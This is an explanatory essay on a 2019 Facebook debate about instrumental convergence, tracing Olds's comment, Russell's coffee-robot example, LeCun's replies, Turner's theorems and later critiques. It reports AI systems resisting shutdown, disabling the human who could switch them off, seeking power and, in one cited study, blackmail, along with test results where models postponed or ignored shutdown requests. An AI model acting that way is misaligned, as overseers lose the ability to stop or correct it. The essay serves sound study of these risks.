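# Elliot Olds's argument in the 2019 Facebook debate on AI risk

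## What did Elliot Olds say, and what was the comment answering?

In late September 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, posted a short article on Facebook that argued against fear of a takeover by intelligent machines. Elliot Olds replied in a comment of three short paragraphs. He argued that staying in operation and gaining power help with almost any goal, so an AI might seek both even if nobody designed it to. This argument had circulated among people worried about AI for more than a decade. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor whose AI textbook is among the most widely used, backed Olds with a small mathematical example. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoff Hinton for work on neural networks, asked LeCun to respond, and a long public argument followed.

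### The article

Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on its blog network on 26 September 2019. LeCun, who was also a professor at New York University, wrote it with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who appears in the thread as Tony. They argued against the idea of an AI takeover shown in film and fiction. Their examples are HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew, and Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, which starts a nuclear war. Such stories assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do whatever it must to survive, and LeCun and Zador ask why it would want to.

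LeCun and Zador base their answer on evolution. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals, goals came from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence, they write, no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. People tend to think the two belong together because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence also helped an individual dominate the others. AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct, and without one LeCun and Zador see no source for an urge to dominate.

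LeCun and Zador take their evidence from elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over access to them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This is reasonable evidence that a creature can be intelligent without a drive to dominate, and nobody in the surviving parts of the thread disputed it.

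LeCun and Zador also don't regard AI as harmless. They expect armies to use it as a weapon and some workers to lose their jobs to it, and they think it may widen inequality. They complain that the Terminator scenario distracts from these risks. They write that even in the worst case, the robots will remain under human command.

LeCun and Zador write that because a machine's intelligence is not tied to survival, it "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This claim matters more than the elephants for what came next, and their opponents not only agreed with it but had built their own case on it.

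### Instrumental goals

An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, rather than for its own sake. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for most people. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and power. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whether through money, other resources, influence or freedom of action.

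Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the argument about machines in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", and in a talk at a conference in Memphis that March. The transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses a chess robot as its example because nobody thinks of chess as dangerous. If the robot picks its actions by how much good chess they lead to, it will act to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it cannot play chess when it is off. Space, time, energy and matter would also help it, as they would help with almost any goal, and its goal does not include caring whom it hurts to get them. Omohundro meant the argument to hold however engineers built the system, including with neural networks.

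A later post, Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), addresses the reassurance that one can always unplug the machine. It points out that a chess-playing robot that expects a particular engineer to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to kill that engineer, since its goal gives no negative weight to murder. The robot also has a reason to acquire money, which it could use to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro proposed building prosocial terms into the machine's goals and constraining it with laws and enforcement, much as human societies do with sociopaths.

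It was the philosopher Nick Bostrom who gave the idea its name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is close to what LeCun and Zador would write seven years later. The second is the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's formulation, there are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

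- self-preservation
- keeping one's present final goals
- improving one's own intelligence
- better technology
- more resources

The argument for self-preservation requires that the agent have a goal that extends some way into the future, and that it can do more for that goal if it still exists. The agent does not have to value its own existence at all.

Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. His example was the tax return, which people fill out without having a drive to do so. LeCun and Zador's 2019 article is about drives in this psychological sense, which the instrumental argument does not require.

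Bostrom also included the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and from there it spread well beyond specialists. By 2018, academics had also published critiques of it. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) looked for weaknesses in the thesis from four angles, including moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) and the messiness of human motivation.

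### The comment

Olds tells LeCun that the "smart people" who worry most about AI seeking power do so because "power and survival are instrumental goals for almost any ultimate goal". LeCun and Zador had attributed the fear to a habit of confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. That may well be true of filmgoers, but it doesn't describe Bostrom, whose 2012 paper opens with a warning against reading human motives into machines. Olds is correcting their account of why people worry, and the correction would hold even if the argument Olds reports were wrong.

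In the second paragraph, Olds stops reporting the argument and asserts it himself, with an example. He writes that if a generally intelligent AI has the goal of making as much money as possible in the stock market, it will resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with the goal. It would also try to become more powerful, because more power would help it make money more effectively.

Suppose the AI ranks plans only by expected profit, and it compares a plan in which its operators switch it off tonight with one in which it trades for another year. It would rank the second plan higher, and would favor any action that costs little and makes that plan more likely. Extra capital, computing power or influence over the companies it trades in would also raise expected profit. None of this requires the AI to have an instinct or an evolutionary history.

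LeCun and Zador had asked whether a machine would have a drive to dominate, given that evolution never gave it one and its makers have no reason to. Olds asks instead whether the behaviour people fear would follow from an ordinary goal that somebody did have a reason to give it. Even if true, the article's claims about primates, elephants and testosterone don't answer this question, because they concern where drives come from. It would weaken Olds's argument if there were reason to think that a capable system with a goal would not notice that shutdown gets in the way, or would not act on it, or that its makers would reliably prevent it from doing so.

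Olds leaves room for that last possibility, writing that the behaviour is the natural consequence of giving a smart agent a goal "unless we do ...". This condition makes the claim much weaker than a prediction of disaster. It limits the claim to what happens by default and puts the burden of preventing it on whoever builds the system. Olds does not say what preventing it would involve, how hard it would be to get right, or how likely developers are to try. Most of the later quarrel between Russell and LeCun was about these open questions. Olds also does not estimate the size of the risk, and attributes the words "big risk" to the people who are worried.

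The stock market example has a small drawback. Money is already a form of power, so an AI told to maximise money is pursuing something like power from the start, and a sceptic could reply that its designers had asked for that. This is less of a problem with Omohundro's chess robot or the coffee-fetching robot that Russell brought up directly below Olds's comment. But the stock market example is realistic. Investment firms do want machines that make as much money as possible, and no amount of profit would complete the task.

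Very little of this was new in 2019. Elon Musk had used a financial example in a 2016 Werner Herzog film. As Fortune (2016) reported, he imagined a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI responds by betting against consumer stocks, buying defence stocks and starting a war. Musk's point was slightly different from Olds's, because the AI starts the war to make money directly, not to avoid shutdown. Olds's condition was also old. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's 2008 definition of the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Olds's wording is similar enough to suggest that he borrowed it, directly or indirectly. There was a precedent for the exasperation too, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, where Omohundro (2016) reduced the shutdown argument to a sentence about chess, reported that a nine-year-old nephew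 had no trouble with it, and recalled lectures at which audience members had stood up red in the face to object.

Olds raised a familiar argument that was noticeably missing from the discussion and asked LeCun about it. He ended his comment by complaining that LeCun had often written that people shouldn't worry so much about AI, but "I've never seen you address this point directly".

The complaint is fair to the article, which doesn't mention instrumental goals. It is more doubtful as a description of LeCun's public statements in general, and depends heavily on what "directly" means. A year earlier, in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) had put Bostrom's worry to LeCun, which is that an AI with no innate need to take over the world could still pursue a goal in a harmful way. LeCun first called the standard example of a machine that turns the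 universe into paper clips unrealistic. When Ford pressed him, he answered that people would train a machine's values much as they bring up children, and would not have to get everything right in advance. This answer addressed a related point, but neither of them raised survival or power as a means to the goal.

In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast from around the same period, Fridman asked LeCun about HAL, which kills astronauts who would interfere with its mission. LeCun called this an example of value misalignment, and said that a machine with an objective and no constraints will do damaging things to achieve it if it has the power. In the article, HAL had illustrated a confused idea about self-preservation. Here LeCun accepted the mechanism that Olds would describe, and added that the remedy was to put in constraints, as societies do with laws.

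### The record of the thread

The fullest record used by later readers is Ben Pace's *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. Pace reproduced the conversation to archive it, tidied the formatting, corrected some typos and offered to make changes for anyone quoted. Parlons Futur published a selection, *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, and said it had left out most of the many other participants for clarity.

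Pace includes an argument between Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, and Richard Mallah over whether anyone would build a machine without aligning it to human values. Parlons Futur omits both of them, but opens with exchanges that Pace lacks, between LeCun and two other commenters, Chris Rose and Emilio Frangella, about the physical limits on intelligence. Olds's comment comes after these exchanges, which contain two of the five replies that LeCun later gave to Russell, on the physical vulnerability of large machines and on building a second machine to disable the first. Both versions contain only one comment by Olds, and its text is the same in each except for a typo that Pace missed. The Facebook thread was longer than either version, so Olds may have written more.

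Pace divides the conversation into two threads. The first contains only Olds's comment and Russell's reply. The second opens with Bengio telling LeCun that he would be curious about the response to "Stuart Russell's point", and LeCun's five numbered replies follow. LeCun doesn't answer or name Olds in either version. By then the question was Russell's, and the example had changed from an AI that makes money without limit to a robot that fetches one cup of coffee.

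Press coverage established that version of the story. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019), published on 10 October with thanks to Pace for the compilation, quotes Russell's example in full, then LeCun's five replies, but leaves Olds out. Russell's quotation ends with the claim that the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation", which is odd without context. In the original thread, it came directly beneath Olds's complaint that LeCun had never addressed the point.

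## Is the argument sound?

### The coffee robot

Russell replied to Olds by recasting the argument as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of choice over time. An MDP has states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of what follows each action, and rewards. The optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected reward. In Russell's MDP, the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off before it does so, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

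Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off before it gets it. A robot that ignores the button gets the coffee 99 times in 100, so its expected reward is 0.99. If it presses the button first, nobody can stop it, and its expected reward is 1. The optimal policy therefore presses the button, and would do so even if the risk were one in a million. The calculation has no term for hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

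"However small" holds only if pressing the button has no downside. Suppose pressing it takes one time step and a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, which is a standard way to give earlier rewards more weight in an MDP. Pressing the button is then worth 0.99. If the risk of a switch-off is 0.5%, going straight for the coffee is worth 0.995, so the optimal policy is to leave the human alone. At a risk of exactly 1%, the two options are equally good. Russell mentioned no such downside, so the claim is correct for the MDP as he described it, but in a real kitchen nearly every action has one.

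Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that attacking people is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because they may retaliate or may have built robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Both objections are easy to add to the example by assuming that an attack carries a 5% chance that somebody stops the robot before it reaches the coffee, and that shielding the switch takes no time or effort and provokes nobody.

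| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Goes straight for the coffee, with a 1% risk of a switch-off | 0.99 |
| Disables the human, at no cost and with no retaliation | 1 |
| Disables the human, with a 5% chance of retaliation | 0.95 |
| Shields its off switch | 1 |

Zador is right that retaliation can make attack the worst option. But retaliation deters the robot only if people are more likely to stop it after an attack than they were to switch it off anyway, so it would deter a stronger machine less. The force field supports Olds's argument more than Zador's. Olds had predicted that an AI would resist shutdown, not that it would kill anyone, and a robot that shields its off switch is resisting shutdown. Russell replied similarly that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also one of the things "we are trying to avoid".

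Russell also complained that Zador had changed the problem, which he likened to denying that 2+2=4 because changing a 2 to a 3 gives a different answer. In the thread, Zador compared the killer coffee robot to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, a solution that is correct but neither natural nor likely. The two were by now defending different claims. Russell's example was enough to show that an agent with an ordinary goal and no survival instinct can have a reason to disable a human, but it couldn't settle how often this would happen, which is what Zador wanted to know.

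### From one goal to almost any goal

Olds's phrase "almost any ultimate goal" is also a claim about frequency. When the Facebook thread appeared, Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove a similar claim. His work led to a theorem, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) presents as a way to clarify the dispute.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Every outcome is permanent. Since we don't know the agent's goal, we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on let the agent choose among 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 times in 100.

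The theorem doesn't need the random draw. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. The proof shows that whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with another outcome's makes staying on best, so the assignments that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" goals. It is a weaker guarantee than three in four, but it covers far more complicated environments. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who dies at once reaches a single game-over state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

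They define power similarly, as the average reward an agent could obtain from a state if it acted optimally, taken over many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

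- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.
- For the shutdown result, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the delay that undid Russell's "however small" counts for nothing.
- Every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally.

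Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense, and write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from anyone else. The theorem therefore supports Olds's claim about survival better than his claim about power in the everyday sense of money and influence.

Turner later called the Facebook debate badly confused, and blamed the lack of a theory like this one. Turner thought the participants should have specified an environment and their beliefs about what the agent's objective might be. They could then have argued about how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that a trained system would learn to seek it. This is a fair criticism of the exchange between Russell and Zador, who never agreed on which situations or goals to count.

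Turner no longer trusts the theorem as a guide to real AI. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the post that had introduced it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The problem is that the reward function in an MDP represents what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas reward in neural network training is a signal that controls how strongly each example changes the network. The trained network need not be trying to obtain that reward. We may therefore learn little about a trained system from a theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function.

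A follow-up paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality and found similar tendencies in a wide range of decision-making rules. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), however, Turner described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regretted thousands of hours of misdirected work on such theorems. But one of the dangers Turner still takes seriously in that essay is that people will turn AI models into agents and instruct them to complete large projects, which is close to what Olds described. In the stock-market example, somebody gives the AI its goal, so the argument doesn't depend on how training might have produced one.

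### Useful to have, and worth pursuing

Philosophers have criticised the method of counting outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Dreamland contains more outcomes than the rest of the world, so by the logic of the theorem most goals would favour going there. In the small case above, if shutdown led to nine distinct outcomes instead of one, staying on would be best only three times in twelve. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting method that produced the original result. The three-in-four figure therefore depends on how one divides the world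 into outcomes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which division is right.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from a gap in Bostrom's thesis, which is that something useful to have is not always worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow also gives the artificial example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. More resources and a better mind might be useful in general, but acquiring them would delay the milk. The one-step delay has the same effect on Russell's robot.

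Olds also infers what an AI "will" do directly from what is useful to it. That inference holds only if the agent would lose much less by resisting shutdown than by being off. This is plausible for a trading system that could earn money for years, but much less so for a robot on a short errand.

Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random, meaning that every way the world might go gets a value independently of the others. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. But Gallow finds three biases. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many situations, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. The last of these is roughly the effect that Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose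 the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More of its possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

The roulette example is effective against the claim that survival helps with every goal. It is weaker against Olds's example, because an agent that wanted money would take the safe option. A separate objection is that real goals may not resemble random draws, and this applies to Gallow's model as much as to Turner's.

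Other philosophers question further steps. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that AI systems will want power enough to override everything else they value. Olds's comment does not have to show this because it does not predict a catastrophe.

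### Do trained models resist shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. Thorstad (2026) describes the design and gives the figures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message saying that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

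OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

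Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they suggest that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which was a stricter standard than Palisade's.

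| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The most effective wording told the models both what took priority and how to comply. In many of the runs where Gemini had not complied, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

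Palisade's researchers accept most of this. They say they never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and that it comes largely from a push to complete the task. But they dispute that clearer instructions make it disappear, since their own strongest wording did not eliminate it in every model. They are also not surprised that someone can find a prompt that removes any one bad behaviour. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and agreed that they worked less well than its own.

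If models resist shutdown because it would stop them finishing a task, their resistance supports Olds's argument, which never claimed that an AI would value its own survival. A commenter made this point below the DeepMind post, and one of the researchers replied by distinguishing two forms of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the task the model has just been given. In the general form, training leaves the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought that the narrow form and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results. Olds's comment describes the narrow form. The models' full compliance with shutdown once the task was over also fits this form, because shutdown could no longer stop them finishing it.

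Telling Russell's coffee robot to accept shutdown would change nothing, because its reward counts only coffee. The language models, however, had been trained to follow instructions, and their behaviour changed a great deal when the instructions changed. A sentence about priorities often supplied the "something special" that Olds's condition calls for, though that may not hold outside a maths test. Thorstad adds that this was a single task in which nobody stood to be harmed, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instruction to comply came from one model.

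Newer tests cover more ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming and command-line tasks, then asked seven current models to respond. They used 150 tasks, six kinds of request and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model on a single set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and four of the seven never exceeded 1.1%.

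Without the signature check, the rates were often much higher. On command-line tasks, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Some of this may be sensible caution about fake stop requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files that the models read during a task, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. Most of the models that failed to stop when there was no signature check also just kept working, which is milder than interfering with a shutdown.

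The models' stated reasons are more relevant to Olds's argument. In 12% to 26% of the responses that did not comply, depending on the set of tasks, the model put the task ahead of the request. In others, the stated reason was that the work was nearly finished. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found the request genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a shutdown request and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but these are the reasons one would expect if Olds was right, though they occur far less often than "it will resist being shut down" suggests.

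There is less evidence about power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation, including one in which models facing shutdown could resort to harmful acts such as blackmail. It rates the evidence as weakly positive, because the scenarios were so pointed that their design might have produced the behaviour. Neither study tested whether a model would acquire resources to protect itself or its goals, and neither did the shutdown tests by Palisade, Google DeepMind, and Biyani and colleagues, so they leave Olds's prediction about power open.

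## Did LeCun answer the point?

When Bengio asked for a response to Russell, LeCun replied that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world", where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them bad objectives and no safeguards. He had met the argument before. In a 2017 Vanity Fair article that he quoted in the thread, Russell called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false" and said people had explained this to him "in very simple terms".

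LeCun did not dispute that an ordinary goal could give a machine a reason to preserve itself, but he denied that competent people would build a machine in which this led to disaster.

### The five replies

LeCun numbered his replies, which appear in full in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off.
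2. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. The objective function is the quantity that an AI system is built or trained to maximise, and a safeguard term is a part added to it to penalise harmful behaviour.
3. One would have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. Education and laws do this for people.
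4. Physics limits the power of any machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun's reply about the delivered coffee is true, but Russell's robot has a reason to disable the human before it delivers the coffee, and what happens afterwards doesn't remove that reason. The reply fits Olds's example even less well. An AI told to make as much money as possible never finishes its task, so it always has a reason to stay switched on.

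On the question of safeguards, LeCun accepts Olds's condition and answers that people would of course do the "something special". How well this answers Olds depends on how hard the "something special" is to do. Suppose a trading AI expects to earn $1 billion from another year of operation, and its developers add a $10 billion penalty for disabling the off switch. The AI leaves the switch alone. But the penalty doesn't cover persuading the operators to wait, or running a copy on somebody else's computers. If either would secure the $1 billion, the AI still has a reason to do it. The developers can penalise those too, but then they have to think of what else the AI might do.

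LeCun answered that people can add whatever they missed. But a new term that lowers future profit is bad for the machine's present objective in much the same way as a shutdown, which is why Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals. Elsewhere in the thread, LeCun argued that machines would be much easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, if necessary by modifying its firmware. That is a real advantage as long as the machine can't prevent the change.

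LeCun explained the point about physics more fully in the exchange with Chris Rose that Parlons Futur preserves. Heat limits how much computing fits into a given volume, and energy and the speed of light limit communication between the parts. A smarter machine therefore has to be larger and use more power, which makes it an easier target. This is persuasive for a machine in one building, but a trading program could run in several data centres, and anyone who wanted to destroy it would have to find them all. The argument also concerns who would win the fight, while Olds had predicted only that the AI would resist. A machine that is easy to attack has more reason to seek protection.

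LeCun's reply about a second machine assumes that both machines have roughly the same resources. But Olds's AI would try to become more powerful, and could be well ahead by the time anyone sent a rival after it. Specialised machines don't always win, either. They do well at narrow tasks, and LeCun says in an interview that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). But stopping an opponent that can change its methods is a much broader task.

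Bengio also worried that defensive machines would have weapons and that their goals could be misaligned too. He thought Russell had hinted at this problem by joking that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve of such machines. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than an army, with jurisdiction over AI systems and not over people. That describes their intended job, but Bengio was worried that they might not stick to it.

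### Brakes and orangutans

After Russell's sharp exchange with Zador about retaliation, LeCun compared warning about AI without safeguards to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He said such a warning was true, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

If Olds is right, an AI with something to maximise gains by disabling whatever can stop it, whereas a car gains nothing by disabling its brakes. The AI's safeguards therefore have to withstand its own attempts to disable them as well as outside hazards. LeCun's other examples from transport are less reassuring. He conceded later in the thread that there would be mistakes, as there had been when early jetliners lost wings and early cars lacked seat belts. Engineers fixed these problems, but often after people had died, and they had the chance to do so because no single crash threatened everyone.

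LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. He asked how else one could explain the lack of domination among non-social animals such as orangutans. Turner, in later discussion below the transcript, thought LeCun was claiming too much. Orangutans show that some kinds of mind do not prioritise power, which Turner accepted as some evidence against expecting machines to seek power. But orangutans might behave differently if they were far more capable, or their kind of mind might be hard to reproduce in a machine. Both are possible even if instrumental goals are not weak in general.

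Turner also put LeCun's argument in a better form. The argument is that some animals seem to have a drive for power and others don't, and developers will be trying to build the kind that doesn't, so there is little reason to expect machines to turn out like humans instead of orangutans. One answer, suggested by Olds's example, is that a firm that builds a trading AI wants it to make as much money as possible, and to pursue that goal far more persistently than an orangutan pursues anything.

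LeCun's account of society also depends on instrumental goals. He wrote that laws work by giving people instrumental goals, such as not stealing in order to avoid punishment. If such goals are strong enough to keep most people from stealing, they could be strong enough to matter in a machine. The strength of an instrumental goal depends on how much it serves the goal behind it, so the more profit Olds's AI expects from staying on, the stronger its reason to avoid shutdown.

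### Would anybody build it?

Francesca Rossi, like LeCun, was puzzled that anyone would design a robot that could kill people without also giving it priorities that put a human life above fetching coffee. Rossi considered value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people want, an open research problem, but was more optimistic than Russell and expected a combination of symbolic reasoning and machine learning to help.

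Richard Mallah gave two reasons for doubt. He said that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective function, and that people have strong social and economic reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough. The second reason applies directly to a trading firm, because every limit on its AI costs the firm some profit now to protect against something that may never happen.

Russell replied to Rossi that people build misaligned machines "all the time". In what he called the standard model of AI, engineers assume that the objective is fixed and known, then build a machine to optimise it. His examples included social media systems that maximise clicks. He did not think anyone could work out the right objective in advance and install it, and he wanted AI systems to remain uncertain about what people value.

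LeCun replied with the example of Facebook, his employer. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He added that it had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. To LeCun, this showed how a company notices bad side effects and changes the objective.

Russell thought the example "makes my point for me", since Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong. He argued that the platform was extremely powerful despite not being especially intelligent, because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and that capable people had still given it the wrong objective. He added that it was presumably still optimising some fixed objective, inside a profit-maximising corporation that nobody can switch off.

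This case counts against LeCun's confidence that competent people will choose good objectives for powerful systems, though it supports his claim that they can correct bad ones. But a system that ranks posts couldn't detect that engineers were about to change its objective, let alone prevent it, so the case doesn't test Olds's reason for thinking correction would be difficult.

In a later conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun again called it very unlikely that people smart enough to build superintelligent systems would not be smart enough to design good objectives for them. The Facebook story is a reason to doubt this inference. The company was very good at building a system that maximised clicks, but that did not mean it knew whether to maximise them.

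LeCun had also written that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He said that fossil-fuel companies were built to make profit, had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and ran a successful campaign to keep burning carbon. This is the closest the thread comes to a real case of Olds's prediction about power, since the companies used money and influence to protect their ability to make more money. It is only an analogy, because people with their own motives ran those companies.

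### Time to correct mistakes

Bengio summarised the dispute as whether people can handle value misalignment. He thought this was a reasonable hope but not a certainty. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. The number was only an illustration, but it helps explain how people who agreed on so much could seem to disagree so strongly. If failure killed all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would mean an expected loss of 8 million lives.

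Bengio's strongest objection to LeCun was that society has less warning and less time to react as agents become more powerful and intelligent. Mistakes in the incentives of individual people did limited, local damage. More powerful and intelligent agents find it easier to exploit gaps between their incentives and the common good, and each gap does more damage. LeCun's plan to add new terms after bad behaviour appears works only if people survive the behaviour and still control the machine.

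Bengio could also imagine an AI clever enough to foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set that objective, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network generates outputs such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from photographs. Bengio pointed out that if the discriminator stops learning, the generator tends to settle on a single kind of output that scores well. An AI trained to satisfy a fixed judge could likewise find something that the judge scores highly but nobody wants. Bengio took this as a reason for more research and said he was not afraid of the challenge.

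Near the end, LeCun listed four things on which he and Russell might agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objective functions must therefore be open to change.
- People must change them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train the finer details through interaction, much as one educates a child, without reprogramming the system.

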